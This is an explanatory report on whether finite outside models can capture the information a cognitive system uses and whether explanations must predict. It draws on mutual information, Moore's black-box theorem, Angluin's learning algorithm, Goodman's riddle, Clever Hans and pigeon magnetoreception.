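# Can an Outside Model Capture All the Information a Cognitive System Uses, and Must an Explanation Predict?

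## The two questions and how they are connected

An external model is a finite description of what a system responds to and how, written by someone other than the system. Examples include a biologist's list of the sights and sounds that set off a bird's alarm call, and an equation that calculates a shopper's choice from price and brand. This report uses "cognitive system" broadly to mean anything that takes in information and uses it to guide what it does, including a worm, a language model or a person.

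The first question is whether a finite list of variables in an outside model can capture all the information a cognitive system uses. To answer it, a theorist has to individuate pieces of information, which means distinguishing each one from the others and saying what it is. The second question is whether a model has to predict in order to explain. Mostly different people have worked on the two questions, but they are connected because a failed prediction is the usual sign that a model has left something out. Anyone who suspects that every model leaves something out will therefore want to know how much a failed prediction counts against a model as an explanation.

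### Information carried and information used

"Information" has a standard measure, which comes from the engineer Claude Shannon. The mutual information between two things X and Y is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where p(x,y) is the probability of finding X in state x and Y in state y together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each state taken alone. If X and Y have nothing to do with each other, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the sum. The unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *MINT*, a description of a software toolbox for neuroscientists, gloss the quantity as how well an ideal observer can predict X from single observations of Y. This is information carried: what somebody could in principle learn about one thing from the state of another.

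Suppose a robot patrols a corridor with a lamp in it. The lamp is on for half of the robot's rounds, when it is red and warm, and off for the other half, when it is dark and cold. The robot stops whenever the lamp is on and otherwise rolls past. An observer finds only two combinations of colour and behaviour, red with stopping and dark with rolling past, each with probability ½. Each combination contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit, so colour and behaviour share exactly one bit. By the same calculation, heat and behaviour also share one bit. It is the same bit, because an observer who already knows the colour learns nothing more from the heat.

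The robot has no colour sensor, and its brakes respond to a heat sensor. But the observer notices the colour first and writes a model that lists colour.

Watching for another thousand rounds will not expose the mistake. What will is an intervention, which means changing one factor while holding the others fixed, to see whether behaviour changes. The observer fits a cold red bulb and the robot rolls past it. She hides a warm plate behind dark glass and the robot stops. If she sets colour and heat by separate coin tosses from then on, the mutual information between colour and stopping drops to zero, while heat keeps its full bit. Heat was the information used, the part of the information carried that makes a difference to what the system does. (Even now she knows only that something about warmth matters. A warm plate gives off infrared radiation and also heats the air around it, and separating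 those would take another round of interventions.)

Neuroscientists regularly face the robot problem. An electrode can show that a cell fires at the sight of an edge, but not that the brain uses the cell's firing as information about edges. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) object that inferring the second from the first treats the experimenter as the receiver. The experimenter can read the signal, but it remains open whether any other part of the brain does. If the cell's firing rate never changes anything downstream, it is not part of the brain's code, however well it tracks edges. They give the example of a thermostat. In the ordinary kind, current in the wire means "heater on". In another, each pulse of current turns the heater on if it was off and off if it was on, so somebody who measured only the wire could not tell which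 a pulse had done. An external model therefore often needs variables for the inside of the system as well as for its surroundings. *Information in Explaining Cognition* (2022) includes a category of endogenous information, which comes from the system's expectations, goals and bodily state, and separates it from what the senses deliver.

Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, go some way towards measuring the use of information without intervening. They take trial-by-trial records of a stimulus, a neural response and an animal's choice, and compute how much of the information that the response carries about the stimulus also informs the choice. They call this intersection information. It can be zero even when the response carries information about both the stimulus and the choice, and the animal's choices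 follow the stimulus, because the animal may not read out any of the sensory information in that response. For instance, the response might affect the choice only through something unrelated to the stimulus, such as attention.

Lorenz and colleagues applied the measure to the auditory cortex of mice that were telling tones apart. About 23 neurons seemed enough to account for the mice's performance when the researchers counted all the information the neurons carried about the tones, but it took about 34 when they counted only the information that informed the choices. Both figures are extrapolations from groups of 20 neurons, but counting all the information clearly underestimates how many neurons are needed.

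Still, the measure relies on correlations, which can't always show whether a signal is used. If the robot has a working colour sensor whose output connects to nothing, the lamp, the sensor and the stopping agree on every round. The formula of Pica and colleagues then gives a full bit of intersection information for the sensor, even though it has no effect on the robot's behaviour. A zero is good evidence that a signal goes unused, but a positive value doesn't establish that a signal is used if it always agrees with another one.

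Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define meaningful information through an intervention: they scramble the correlations between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system lasts less well afterwards. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster over the next year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air are, an hour later, much as they would have been. But if birds that have hidden their winter food are moved to a random forest, more of them die, because their memories no longer match where the food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningful only if losing it makes the system last less well, and treat the rest as incidental correlation.

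This is stricter than information used as defined above. When a robot stops at a warm lamp, the information it uses to do so counts only if stopping helps the robot continue to exist. Although the definition aims at what matters to the system itself, a researcher still has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, how long to observe it, and what distribution of starting conditions to assume. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss ways to make these choices objectively by finding the ones that maximize the measured information. Until someone does this, the answer to what information a system uses depends partly on the researcher's choices.

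### How a model can fall short

The observer who listed colour made the simplest kind of mistake by leaving something the robot uses out of her model. She can fix this, at least in principle, by finding the missing variable and adding it.

Suppose she has done so, and her model, which includes heat, is complete. She may still be unable to show that it is. If her notebook covers nine thousand rounds, it fits equally well with a rival model in which the robot responds to heat on every round except the ten-thousandth. A model is identifiable when the available evidence is compatible with it and with no rival, and even a true model may not be identifiable. Adding variables doesn't help, since none is missing. The next section explains a theorem by Edward Moore that makes this problem precise for sealed machines.

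Years of bumping into walls could also dent the robot's casing in a way that happens to funnel a draught from a ventilator onto the heat sensor. The robot's stops would then depend on whether the ventilator is running. No reasonable list of variables drawn up on the first day would have included the ventilator. An observer can add it afterwards, so the final model may be complete and even testable, but nobody could have written that model beforehand. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman holds that evolution works like this all the time, and that nobody can "prestate" its possibilities, meaning list them before the system evolves.

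Evidence for one of these complaints can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. Scientists may have overlooked a cue in some animal that they could have found, and their current model may be right even if no experiment can single out the true one.

### Explanation as deduction

Whether any of this makes a model a worse explanation depends on what an explanation is. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave the classic answer in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. When a mercury thermometer is dipped quickly into hot water, the column first drops a little and then rises. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room. It rises when the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim divide the statements in this account into two kinds. Some describe conditions in the particular case, such as that the glass tube was partly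 full of mercury and was put into hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together these statements form the explanans, and they logically imply the explanandum, the statement that the column dropped and then rose.

They set four requirements. The explanandum must follow deductively from the explanans, the deduction must need at least one general law, the explanans must be testable, and its statements must be true. They thought the pattern also held for psychology, where researchers use laws of learning or conditioning to explain the behaviour of laboratory animals and human subjects. But they granted that such laws are seldom as general or precise as those of physics. Their analysis covers exceptionless laws but defers statistical ones, which limits its use to anyone who studies behaviour.

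If the laws and conditions entail the event, a person who knew them early enough could have deduced the event before it happened. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, gives the example of a cannonball, where a gunner could have predicted the ball's path using the same derivation from Newton's mechanics that explains it after the shot. For Hempel and Oppenheim, the difference between explaining and predicting is practical and depends on what the reasoner knows and when. Philosophers came to call this view the symmetry thesis, which holds that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction as an explanation.

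Hempel and Oppenheim knew that ordinary explanations fall short of their standard. People say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed, but nobody could have deduced the accident from that alone. Hempel and Oppenheim call such an explanation incomplete. The missing pieces are sometimes easy to supply, as when somebody says that a lump of sugar vanished because it went into hot tea. When nobody can supply them, the explanation at best reports a correlation and indicates where research might go next. A model of an animal that omits some of the information the animal uses would presumably be incomplete in one of these two ways.

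The thesis drew heavy criticism from the late 1950s on, some of it from philosophers thinking about evolution, and most philosophers of science had given it up by the end of the 1960s. Douglas notices that a paragraph of the 1948 paper disappeared along with the thesis. It attributed the importance of explanation to its predictive force, which lets people anticipate events and to some extent control them. Hempel left the paragraph out when he reprinted the paper in 1965.

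### Forecasts and conditional predictions

"Prediction" can mean either a forecast or a conditional prediction, and the rest of the discussion has to keep the two apart. A forecast states beforehand what will happen, while a conditional prediction states what would happen if certain conditions held. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher drew much the same distinction between predictions of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place" and what he called unconditional prophecies, "Y will take place". He thought that natural science deals mainly in the conditional kind. To derive a forecast from a conditional prediction, a scientist has to add the information that the conditions are fulfilled, and over long periods this works only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can forecast eclipses because the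 solar system is such a system. Popper argued that human societies are not.

The robot example shows how far the two can diverge. The observer who believes the robot responds to colour forecasts every stop correctly as long as the lamps stay as they are, because these forecasts require only information carried. She wrongly predicts what the robot would do at a cold red bulb, because that conditional prediction depends on the information used. Her colleague, who knows about the heat sensor, predicts this case correctly, but he cannot forecast whether the robot will stop at noon tomorrow unless he knows whether the lamp will be on.

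The answer to "must an explanation predict?" may therefore differ between the two kinds of prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim required only that the explanans *could* have served as the basis of a prediction, had somebody taken account of it in time. Read strictly, this requirement is met even when no one could have learned the conditions before the event, so an event that nobody could forecast is not enough to refute them. Douglas loosens the idea differently, by tying prediction to what the predictor knows rather than to when the event happens. She counts a claim about undiscovered evidence as a prediction even if that evidence has been in the ground for millions of years.

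### The argument

The pieces now fit into an argument, which the cases in the following sections put to the test.

1. An external model is finite, so it draws finitely many distinctions.
2. A system may respond to a difference that the model does not draw.
3. When it does, predictions made from the model can fail.
4. If explanation does not require prediction, the model may explain the system all the same.

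Every step can be disputed. A short list of variables doesn't obviously mean a short list of distinctions, since temperature alone can take endlessly many values and one formula can cover them all. A defender of the first step has to appeal to the limited precision of instruments or to the finite number of cases anyone can check.

The second step depends heavily on the word "may". A page of description might capture everything in a robot with one sensor and a brake, but experiments would have to show whether a worm or a person contains anything that such a description would miss. The step also depends on what counts as responding. A stray voltage spike that halts the robot certainly affects its behaviour, but it is less clear whether the spike is *information* that the robot uses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would not count it as such unless it affected the robot's survival.

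The third step is safer for conditional predictions than for forecasts. If heat and redness always occur together outside the laboratory, the colour model's forecasts can stay correct indefinitely.

Someone who accepts the symmetry thesis will reject the "if" in the last step. Douglas does not defend the thesis, but she too would be critical of the model, because she would regard an explanation that generates no new testable predictions as scientifically suspect. Even granting the "if" leaves open which incomplete models explain. The colour model does not explain the robot's stops at all, because colour has no part in producing them. The heat model that doesn't separate infrared radiation from warm air is also incomplete, but it seems right as far as it goes. Anyone who gives up prediction as the test of an explanation needs some other way to tell those two models apart.

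## A sealed machine: what finite observation can establish

The observer of the corridor robot corrected her model by changing heat and colour separately. If she now studies a sealed machine with a few labelled buttons, her record will never prove that her description of the machine is complete, however long she continues. This is true even though she can press any button as often as she likes and the machine makes no random errors.

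### The black box and its table

Electrical engineers sometimes had to assess a sealed device without opening it, for instance to decide whether to repair or scrap a bomb-sight that had stopped working. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, turned the sealed device into a general model of investigation, the black box. Chris Fields's *Building the Observer into the System* (2016) defines a black box as a system about which no observer can have more information than a finite list of inputs and outputs, each of finite length. The observer can form hypotheses about what is inside, but these don't count as information, and the observer can test them only by sending in more inputs. The list is finite because recording a bit takes energy (at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature), and no observer has an unlimited supply.

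The simplest thing to put in such a box is a finite-state machine. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a finite set of inputs. At each step it receives an input, produces an output and moves to a next state. Both the output and the next state depend only on the current state and the input, so the state is all that the machine retains of its past. A coin-operated turnstile needs two states:

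| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | push | stays shut | locked |
| locked | coin | clicks | unlocked |
| unlocked | push | turns | locked |
| unlocked | coin | returns the coin | unlocked |

This is the turnstile's machine table, the full list of what it can do. A finite external model can therefore capture everything that a finite-state machine responds to, but the observer has no way to know that she has the whole table.

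Sometimes her record shows that she has left out a variable. If the turnstile seems to be locked and a push has different results on different days, she must look for another variable. A chemist may find a reaction erratic until she takes traces of chloride into account, and rats' reactions to different diets looked inconsistent until Frederick Gowland Hopkins discovered vitamins. But a consistent record may still be missing a variable.

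### Moore's theorem

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite record can show that a table is complete. He allowed the experimenter as many copies of the machine as she wants, all starting in the same state, and a free choice of what to enter into each. Even then, there are always other machines that would have produced the same results but that some further test would distinguish from the real one. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2018) quotes Moore's statement of the theorem.

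We can prove this by building such a machine. Let S be the real machine, n its number of states, and L the number of steps in the longest test. The rival is a copy of S with a counter that advances by one at each step until it reaches L. While the counter is below L, the rival outputs what S would, and from then on it outputs something else. It is still a finite-state machine, with at most n × (L + 1) states, one for each combination of a state of S and a reading of the counter. No recorded test lasts longer than L steps, so the rival would have given the same results in all of them, but any test of L + 1 steps would expose the difference. Giving the counter any larger limit makes another rival, so there are infinitely many.

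Two machines each have a single button. The constant machine outputs 0 at every press and needs only one state. The delayed machine outputs 0 for the first thousand presses and 1 on every press after that. An observer who stops after a thousand presses has the same record from both.

The delay does require extra states. The delayed machine has to be in a different state at each of the first thousand presses, because if it ever returned to an earlier one it would repeat the same loop of 0s forever. It also needs a state that outputs 1, so if the observer presses once more and sees the 1, she knows that the machine has at least 1,001 states. As Fields points out, observations can put a lower limit on the number of a system's states but never an upper one.

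A machine needs few parts to have many states, though. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, which is enough for the delayed machine. Sixty-four switches have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a counter with that many states would take 585 years to run through them at a billion steps a second. Alarm clocks and time bombs change their behaviour after a long count, as Fields notes, and so do many computer programs and organisms.

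Moore's theorem bears only on how sure the observer can be that her model omits nothing the system uses. It does not show that the model is wrong or that an external model must leave something out. If the machine really is the constant one, "always outputs 0" describes its behaviour completely, but the model is not identifiable because the observer's record is also compatible with rival models.

Even the full table would not reveal the mechanism. A heavy wheel turned through a spring, with its rim dragging in liquid, obeys the same equation as a certain circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If an engineer matches the values and hides the parts, no one can distinguish the wheel from the circuit by testing inputs and outputs, however long the test runs. An explanation that cites a system's parts needs evidence from inside the system, which is available for some of the systems in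 later sections.

### A limit on the number of states

Moore's rivals all need extra states, so an observer who knows a limit on the machine's number of states can establish more. For example, if two ten-state machines give the same outputs as each other over their first 19 steps for every possible sequence of inputs, they will always give the same outputs when their inputs match.

To see why, pool all twenty states and put two in the same group at stage k if they give the same outputs for every string of k inputs. At stage 0, all twenty are in one group. Later stages can split groups but never merge them. Two states are together at stage k + 1 exactly when every input produces the same output from both and moves them to states that were together at stage k. So if one stage splits nothing, the next applies the same rule to the same groups, and no later stage splits anything either. Until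 then, every stage adds at least one group, which can happen at most 19 times before each state has its own group. Two starting states that are still together at stage 19 therefore give the same outputs for every longer string too. For machines with m and n states, the same argument gives m + n − 1 steps.

Nineteen presses are sometimes necessary to tell two machines apart. Suppose a one-button machine has ten states in a loop and outputs 1 at presses 10, 20, 30 and so on, and 0 otherwise. Another has a starting state that leads into a loop of nine states, and it outputs 1 at presses 10, 19, 28 and so on, and 0 otherwise. The two machines agree for the first 18 presses and differ at the 19th.

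With one button, the observer needs a single run of 19 presses to know the machine's entire future, provided she is right that it has at most ten states. With two buttons, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 strings of 19 presses. Trying them all takes nearly ten million presses, and she has to return the machine to its starting state before each string. If the limit is twenty states, there are about 550 billion strings of 39 presses each.

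She can't always avoid this work by being clever. Consider a combination lock with two buttons that outputs 1 only if the first nine presses match a secret code. It needs ten states: nine to track how much of the code has been entered correctly, and one for when a press was wrong or the attempt is over. There are 512 possible codes, and a failed attempt rules out only one. Each additional state allows the code to be one press longer, which doubles the number of possible codes.

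### Learning with a teacher

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine without trying every string or knowing in advance how many states it has. It uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner returns the machine to its starting state, enters a string and reads the output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a teacher confirms that it is right or supplies a string for which the proposed machine gives the wrong output.

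The learner records the results in a table, with a row for each string that brings the machine into some state and a column for each follow-up string entered from there. If two rows differ, their strings must lead to different states, because the same follow-up produced different outputs. The learner provisionally treats matching rows as the same state. It keeps adding rows and columns until every one-press extension of a row matches an existing row, and strings with matching rows still match after the same further press. It then proposes a machine with one state for each distinct row. If the teacher objects, the teacher's string leads to at least one new distinct row. A machine with n states can produce at most n distinct rows, so the learner makes at most n proposals. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with n, the number of buttons and the length of the teacher's longest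 string.

The combination lock shows how much of this efficiency comes from the teacher. After a few presses that all give 0, the learner proposes a machine that always outputs 0, and the teacher replies with a string that opens the lock. The learner can then work out all ten states with about two hundred more membership queries. Without a teacher, the learner would have to try the codes one by one. Answering equivalence queries requires prior knowledge of the machine or some other way to compare it with the proposal, and the observer of a black box has neither.

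Random tests can partly replace the teacher. If a proposal passes tests on 459 randomly chosen strings, the learner can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a hundred strings chosen the same way. But a lock with a forty-press code opens for about one random string in a trillion. The constant machine would pass the tests and describe extremely accurately what happens when people press buttons at random, but it would be useless to the safe's owner, who enters the code every morning.

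Angluin's membership queries also assume that the machine can return to its starting state. A mine that explodes when tested cannot do this, nor can an animal that has learned from the first trial. Psychologists who study learning avoid this problem by using a new animal for each test. This requires assuming that all the animals are copies of the same machine, at least in the respects that matter.

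### How much shared information a sample can guarantee

Real observations are often noisy, and the observer may have only samples. She might then measure how much information one variable carries about another instead of compiling the full table. This measurement is limited too, because we can still construct a rival that fits the same record.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns N pairs of observations into a guaranteed lower bound, meaning a number that has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding the true mutual information, whatever the source of the pairs. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the number will with at least 96% probability be no larger than

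$$2\ln N+5$$

For a million pairs, the formula gives 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The true mutual information may be far greater.

Suppose X is a random string of 64 binary digits and Y is always an exact copy of it, so they share 64 bits. The observer sees a million of these pairs, all different. A second source also makes Y a copy of X, but picks each X at random from a fixed list of a hundred trillion strings. Here X and Y share only 46.5 bits, which is enough to identify any string on the list. In a million draws, the chance that any string repeats is about one in two hundred, so the observer would almost certainly see a million different strings from this source too. Unless she already has the list, she can't tell which source she is observing. A lower bound on the shared information that is safe for both sources therefore can't exceed 46.5 bits.

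Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, adapt the argument to procedures that compare two samples: n pairs as they occurred, and n pairs in which X and Y come from separate draws. Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions behind these samples, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A guaranteed lower bound on this divergence will, with high probability, be no more than log n. For a million samples that is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits. Every further bit takes twice as much data, so a guarantee of 100 bits would need around 10³⁰ samples. (These are ceilings. Neither theorem promises that some procedure will reach 20 bits, let alone 47.)

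Let p be the distribution of true pairs and q that of the separate draws. The proof again uses a rival, this time a rival to q: a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/n and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/n of the probability that p gives it, so p's divergence from the mixture can't exceed log n. But with probability at least a quarter, n draws from the mixture include none from p, and the sample is then just like one from q. A procedure that often reported more than log n for samples from q would therefore do so too often for samples from the mixture, where the report would be false.

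Both results depend on the guarantee being distribution-free, meaning that it has to hold for every possible source, including one built to mislead the observer. She can escape the limit by assuming more. If she assumes that the 64 digits of X are independent of one another, and that each depends only on the matching digit of Y, the total is the sum of 64 quantities of at most one bit each, and she can measure each of them well with a few thousand pairs. McAllester and Stratos mention another helpful assumption, that the variables have few possible values, which lets her rule out the long list before she looks at any data.

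She can also use an estimator that lacks the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates mutual information as the difference between two entropies, the uncertainty about X before and after learning Y. The estimate may be too high or too low, but in their experiments on artificial data it was better than those from existing methods based on lower bounds, and it was realistic for real data.

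The limit can matter in practice. Successive video frames share more information when the scene contains more objects. Ozair and colleagues observe that systems that learn by maximising a lower bound on this shared information often pick up only a few of the objects, because a few are enough to tell the true next frame from a random one. All of this concerns the information that is carried rather than the information that a system uses.

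### Can the box be separated from the rest of the world?

So far the observer has assumed that the machine on her bench responds only to its buttons. Fields argues that nothing she observes can justify this assumption. According to his no-boundary theorem, if the observable world contains a black box, then the observable world is itself a black box.

The theorem uses a definition of separability from physics. An observable variable ξ outside the box B, such as the phase of the moon, is separable from B if every state of B is independent of the state of ξ. Suppose that the world contains the black box B but is not itself a black box. Fields reasons that the world must then contain at least one variable ξ that is separable from B, so that B's complete machine table is independent of ξ. But by Moore's theorem, no finite observation can establish this fact about the complete table. He concludes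 that this contradicts the assumption that B is a black box.

The contradiction arises only if somebody *has* the information about ξ. By definition, observers can know only a finite list of facts about a black box, but there may be further facts about it. The constant machine may have nothing to do with the moon. The proof shows only that a rival machine, which outputs 1 during the next total lunar eclipse, fits the same record. The observer can therefore never establish independence with certainty, even if the machine is independent.

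Fields mostly puts it this way himself. He writes that no one can know that ξ is separable. The box really might respond to the engineer's heartbeat or to the moon, as she worried, and she can't *definitively* rule this out. But she can still adopt the hypothesis that the box is independent of both, find evidence for it and make good use of it. He also points out that the proof wouldn't work if she could assume separability from the start.

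Some of Fields's further conclusions sound stronger. One corollary is that observers cannot use their shared environment as a communication channel, because none of them can determine where an output came from. But a telephone line carries information whenever the sounds at one end depend on the sounds at the other, whether or not the listener can prove who is speaking. Fields's own explanation makes the more modest claim that finite observation can't determine that an output is a message from another observer. He also holds that the theorem should lead us to expect violations of Bell's inequality, which limits how strongly measurements on two separated objects can be correlated if each has an independent state of its own. Physicists have found such violations, but our inability to prove that two things are independent gives us no reason to expect any particular correlation between them.

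Fields (2018), in *Decompositional equivalence*, gives an argument that doesn't rely on Moore's theorem. Physicists can divide the universe into subsystems however they like without changing the fundamental interactions. An observer exchanges information with everything outside her across a single boundary, her own. Her results therefore can't show where one object outside her ends and another begins. Elsewhere, he gives the example of a Geiger counter that typically reads 3 both one metre from a certain cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source four times as strong. Someone with only the counter can't tell which source she is near, though another instrument that measured how far she had walked might help.

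This makes the boundary of a "system" partly the describer's choice, much as Kolchinsky and Wolpert found when they had to separate a system from its environment. Some choices are still better than others. Fields accepts that including or omitting a variable that hardly interacts with the system makes no difference to later observations. But omitting one that interacts strongly may lead to a surprise, from which the observer learns something about where to draw the boundary.

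Fields gives the observer only a general reason never to call her list of variables complete. The reason applies equally to the moon, her heartbeat and the colour of her shoes, so it doesn't identify any variable that she has actually missed.

### The reply that this is ordinary induction

One could reply that the sealed machine presents no special difficulty, because every science generalises from finite evidence. Fields more or less agrees. He says that Moore's theorem does not affect the working methods of science and challenges only the assumption that a model is complete. As Popper held for all scientific hypotheses, observation can refute a hypothesis about a black box but never finally confirm it.

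The delayed machine resembles a well-known example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". In the same way, a thousand 0s fit "always 0" and "0 until press 1,001" equally well. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems about what can't be done, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) group Goodman's riddle with other problems of choosing among many models from limited experience. The group also includes the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all methods of induction do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. A method can do better only when the problems have some structure that it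 exploits.

In practice, people don't treat all machines as equally likely. Suppose that before the first press, an observer gives even odds that the machine is constant. She spreads the other half of her belief over machines that first output 1 at press k, giving each k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of that half. After N zeros, the probability of the constant machine is (N + 1)/(N + 2). After a thousand zeros, it is 99.9%, and she puts the chance of a 1 at the next press at about one in a million. Moore's theorem still rules out certainty, but the remaining doubt is too small to matter for most purposes.

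Her confidence depends on the probabilities she assigned at the start. Someone who has heard that the manufacturer fits timers set to a thousand would expect something different at the next press. With familiar machines, observers get such knowledge by seeing similar ones, or by opening one and counting the parts that could hold a memory. They are in a weaker position with an animal or a person, which certainly has memory and whose past can change how it responds, because nobody can give a limit on its number of states that is small enough to test exhaustively. Induction still works for animals and people, but it relies more on assumptions about which kinds of cue and lengths of delay are plausible.

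The reply also doesn't cover every case in this section. Brcic and Yampolskiy separate problems of induction from problems of indistinguishability, where the evidence has lost the relevant information and more of it won't help. Moore's rivals are a problem of induction, because a longer test would tell them apart. The covered wheel and the covered circuit are indistinguishable from outside however long the observer watches, so the observer needs a new kind of evidence.

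The first thousand presses complicate the question of whether an explanation must predict. The constant machine outputs 0 because it can't do anything else, while the delayed machine outputs 0 because its count has not run out. Both explanations would have predicted every output so far, but at most one is true of the box. An observer who prefers the simpler one needs a reason other than its successful predictions, such as knowledge of how people build machines of this kind.

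## Clever Hans and other animals: finding the cue that is used

An observer can run more kinds of tests on an animal than on the sealed machine. She can cover the animal's eyes, attach a magnet to it or record from its brain to test directly whether it uses a particular cue, but she usually has to think of the cue first.

### The horse that answered sums

In 1904, crowds came to a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse called Hans do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him much as one would teach a child, and Hans tapped out his answers with his right forefoot. He also appeared to read, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans answered correctly for several other people too, which made a deliberate trick by von Osten unlikely.

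Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), traced the horse's answers to small movements that the questioners made unknowingly. He began by asking Hans the same kinds of question when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. To keep the answers to sums unknown, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could have known the total.

| Task | Correct when nobody knew the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
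|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 8% of 49 tests | 98% of 42 tests |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When von Osten showed Hans the number 8 on a card without looking at the card first, Hans tapped 14. Once von Osten had seen the card, Hans tapped 8.

Hans was therefore getting the answers from people who knew them, but it was not yet clear how. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear him speaking the question inwardly, and his tests supported this. In 20 trials he blocked the sound, for instance with ear-muffs, and Hans got 95% of the answers wrong. In 28 trials he let the sound through, and Hans got every answer right. The theory predicted these results almost perfectly. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans was sometimes right even with his ears covered, and he did just as well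 when Pfungst did not ask the question at all. Pfungst attributed the original results to autosuggestion. Von Osten had known which trials should fail, and he was unknowingly giving Hans the cue.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinkers. When the horse certainly could not see the questioner, he got 2 of 35 answers right. When he could, he got 89% of 56 right. In an earlier test with smaller blinkers, nobody could be sure in 39 of the 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of these right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see. Counted that way, Hans got about half the answers right without seeing the questioner, which would have suggested that he did not need to.

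Pfungst found the movements by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. To check which moved first, one observer with a stopwatch timed the questioner's head and another timed the hoof. Over 127 measurements, the hoof began its return an average of 0.45 seconds after the jerk, which Pfungst corrected to a reaction time of about 0.3 seconds. The timings for von Osten were less clear because his movements were so slight, and in some early series the observers more often recorded the hoof as moving first.

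Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head without bending his body, Hans began to tap in 29 of 30 tests. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

The movements also explained details that admirers had taken for signs of intelligence. Von Osten bent further forward when he asked for large numbers, and this made Hans tap faster, as if he knew he had a long way to go. Hans sped up in 31 of 34 tests when Pfungst bent further forward halfway through a count of 20. Hans often tapped once too many or too few because the jerks came slightly late or early.

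Pfungst later took the horse's place in a laboratory. He tapped with his hand while each of 25 people concentrated on a number, and he stopped when he saw a signal. All but two of them made the involuntary movement, and none worked out what he was looking for. He attached levers to the heads of four people and measured an average jerk of one millimetre. He estimated that von Osten's jerk was no more than a fifth of a millimetre, but never measured it with the levers.

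Someone who thought Hans could add would have predicted his performances very well, because in an ordinary exhibition the questioner always knew the answer. That theory and Pfungst's differ in their conditional predictions. Only Pfungst's implies that Hans will tap 14 for 3 + 4 if the questioner keeps still for long enough.

### The pigeon's compass

Pfungst had few candidate cues to consider, because horses have roughly the same senses as people. Biologists studying how pigeons find their way home from unfamiliar places had a harder problem, because one of the variables was something no person can knowingly sense.

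Pigeons can use the sun as a compass, but they also get home under cloud. In 1971 the American biologist William Keeton attached small bar magnets to some experienced pigeons and brass bars to others. Under heavy cloud, the birds with brass bars set off towards home, while those with magnets scattered. In sunshine, both groups set off towards home. Three years later, Charles Walcott and Robert Green fitted pigeons with small electric coils around their heads. Under cloud, reversing the current sent many of the birds away from home. This experiment is closer to what Pfungst did when he made Hans tap 14, because it steered the birds rather than just confusing them. However, the effect of bar magnets proved hard to repeat, even for Keeton.

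These experiments added the magnetic field to the list of cues but didn't show how a pigeon detects it. Biologists proposed three kinds of sensor. One was a light-sensitive protein in the eye, whose chemistry might change with the direction of the field. Another was a tiny crystal of magnetite, an iron oxide, that would turn like a compass needle and pull on a nerve cell. The third was an electrical sensor that would detect the current induced as the bird moves through the field. Magnetite seemed for a time to be the answer, after researchers reported iron-rich nerve endings in the pigeon's beak, but in 2012 another team found that the iron-rich cells were macrophages, a type of immune cell.

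In 1882 the French naturalist Camille Viguier suggested that there was an electrical sensor in the inner ear. According to NewsNation's *Pigeons basically have compasses in their heads*, his ideas then fell into obscurity, so the inner ear was not a serious candidate for most of the following century. *Pigeons sense Earth's magnetic field in an unexpected way* reports that interest returned after researchers in 2012 recorded neurons in the pigeon's brainstem that tracked the direction and strength of a magnetic field, in an area that receives signals from the inner ear. In 2019 others calculated that ordinary head-bobbing could induce enough voltage in the ear's semicircular canals to affect sensitive channels on its cells.

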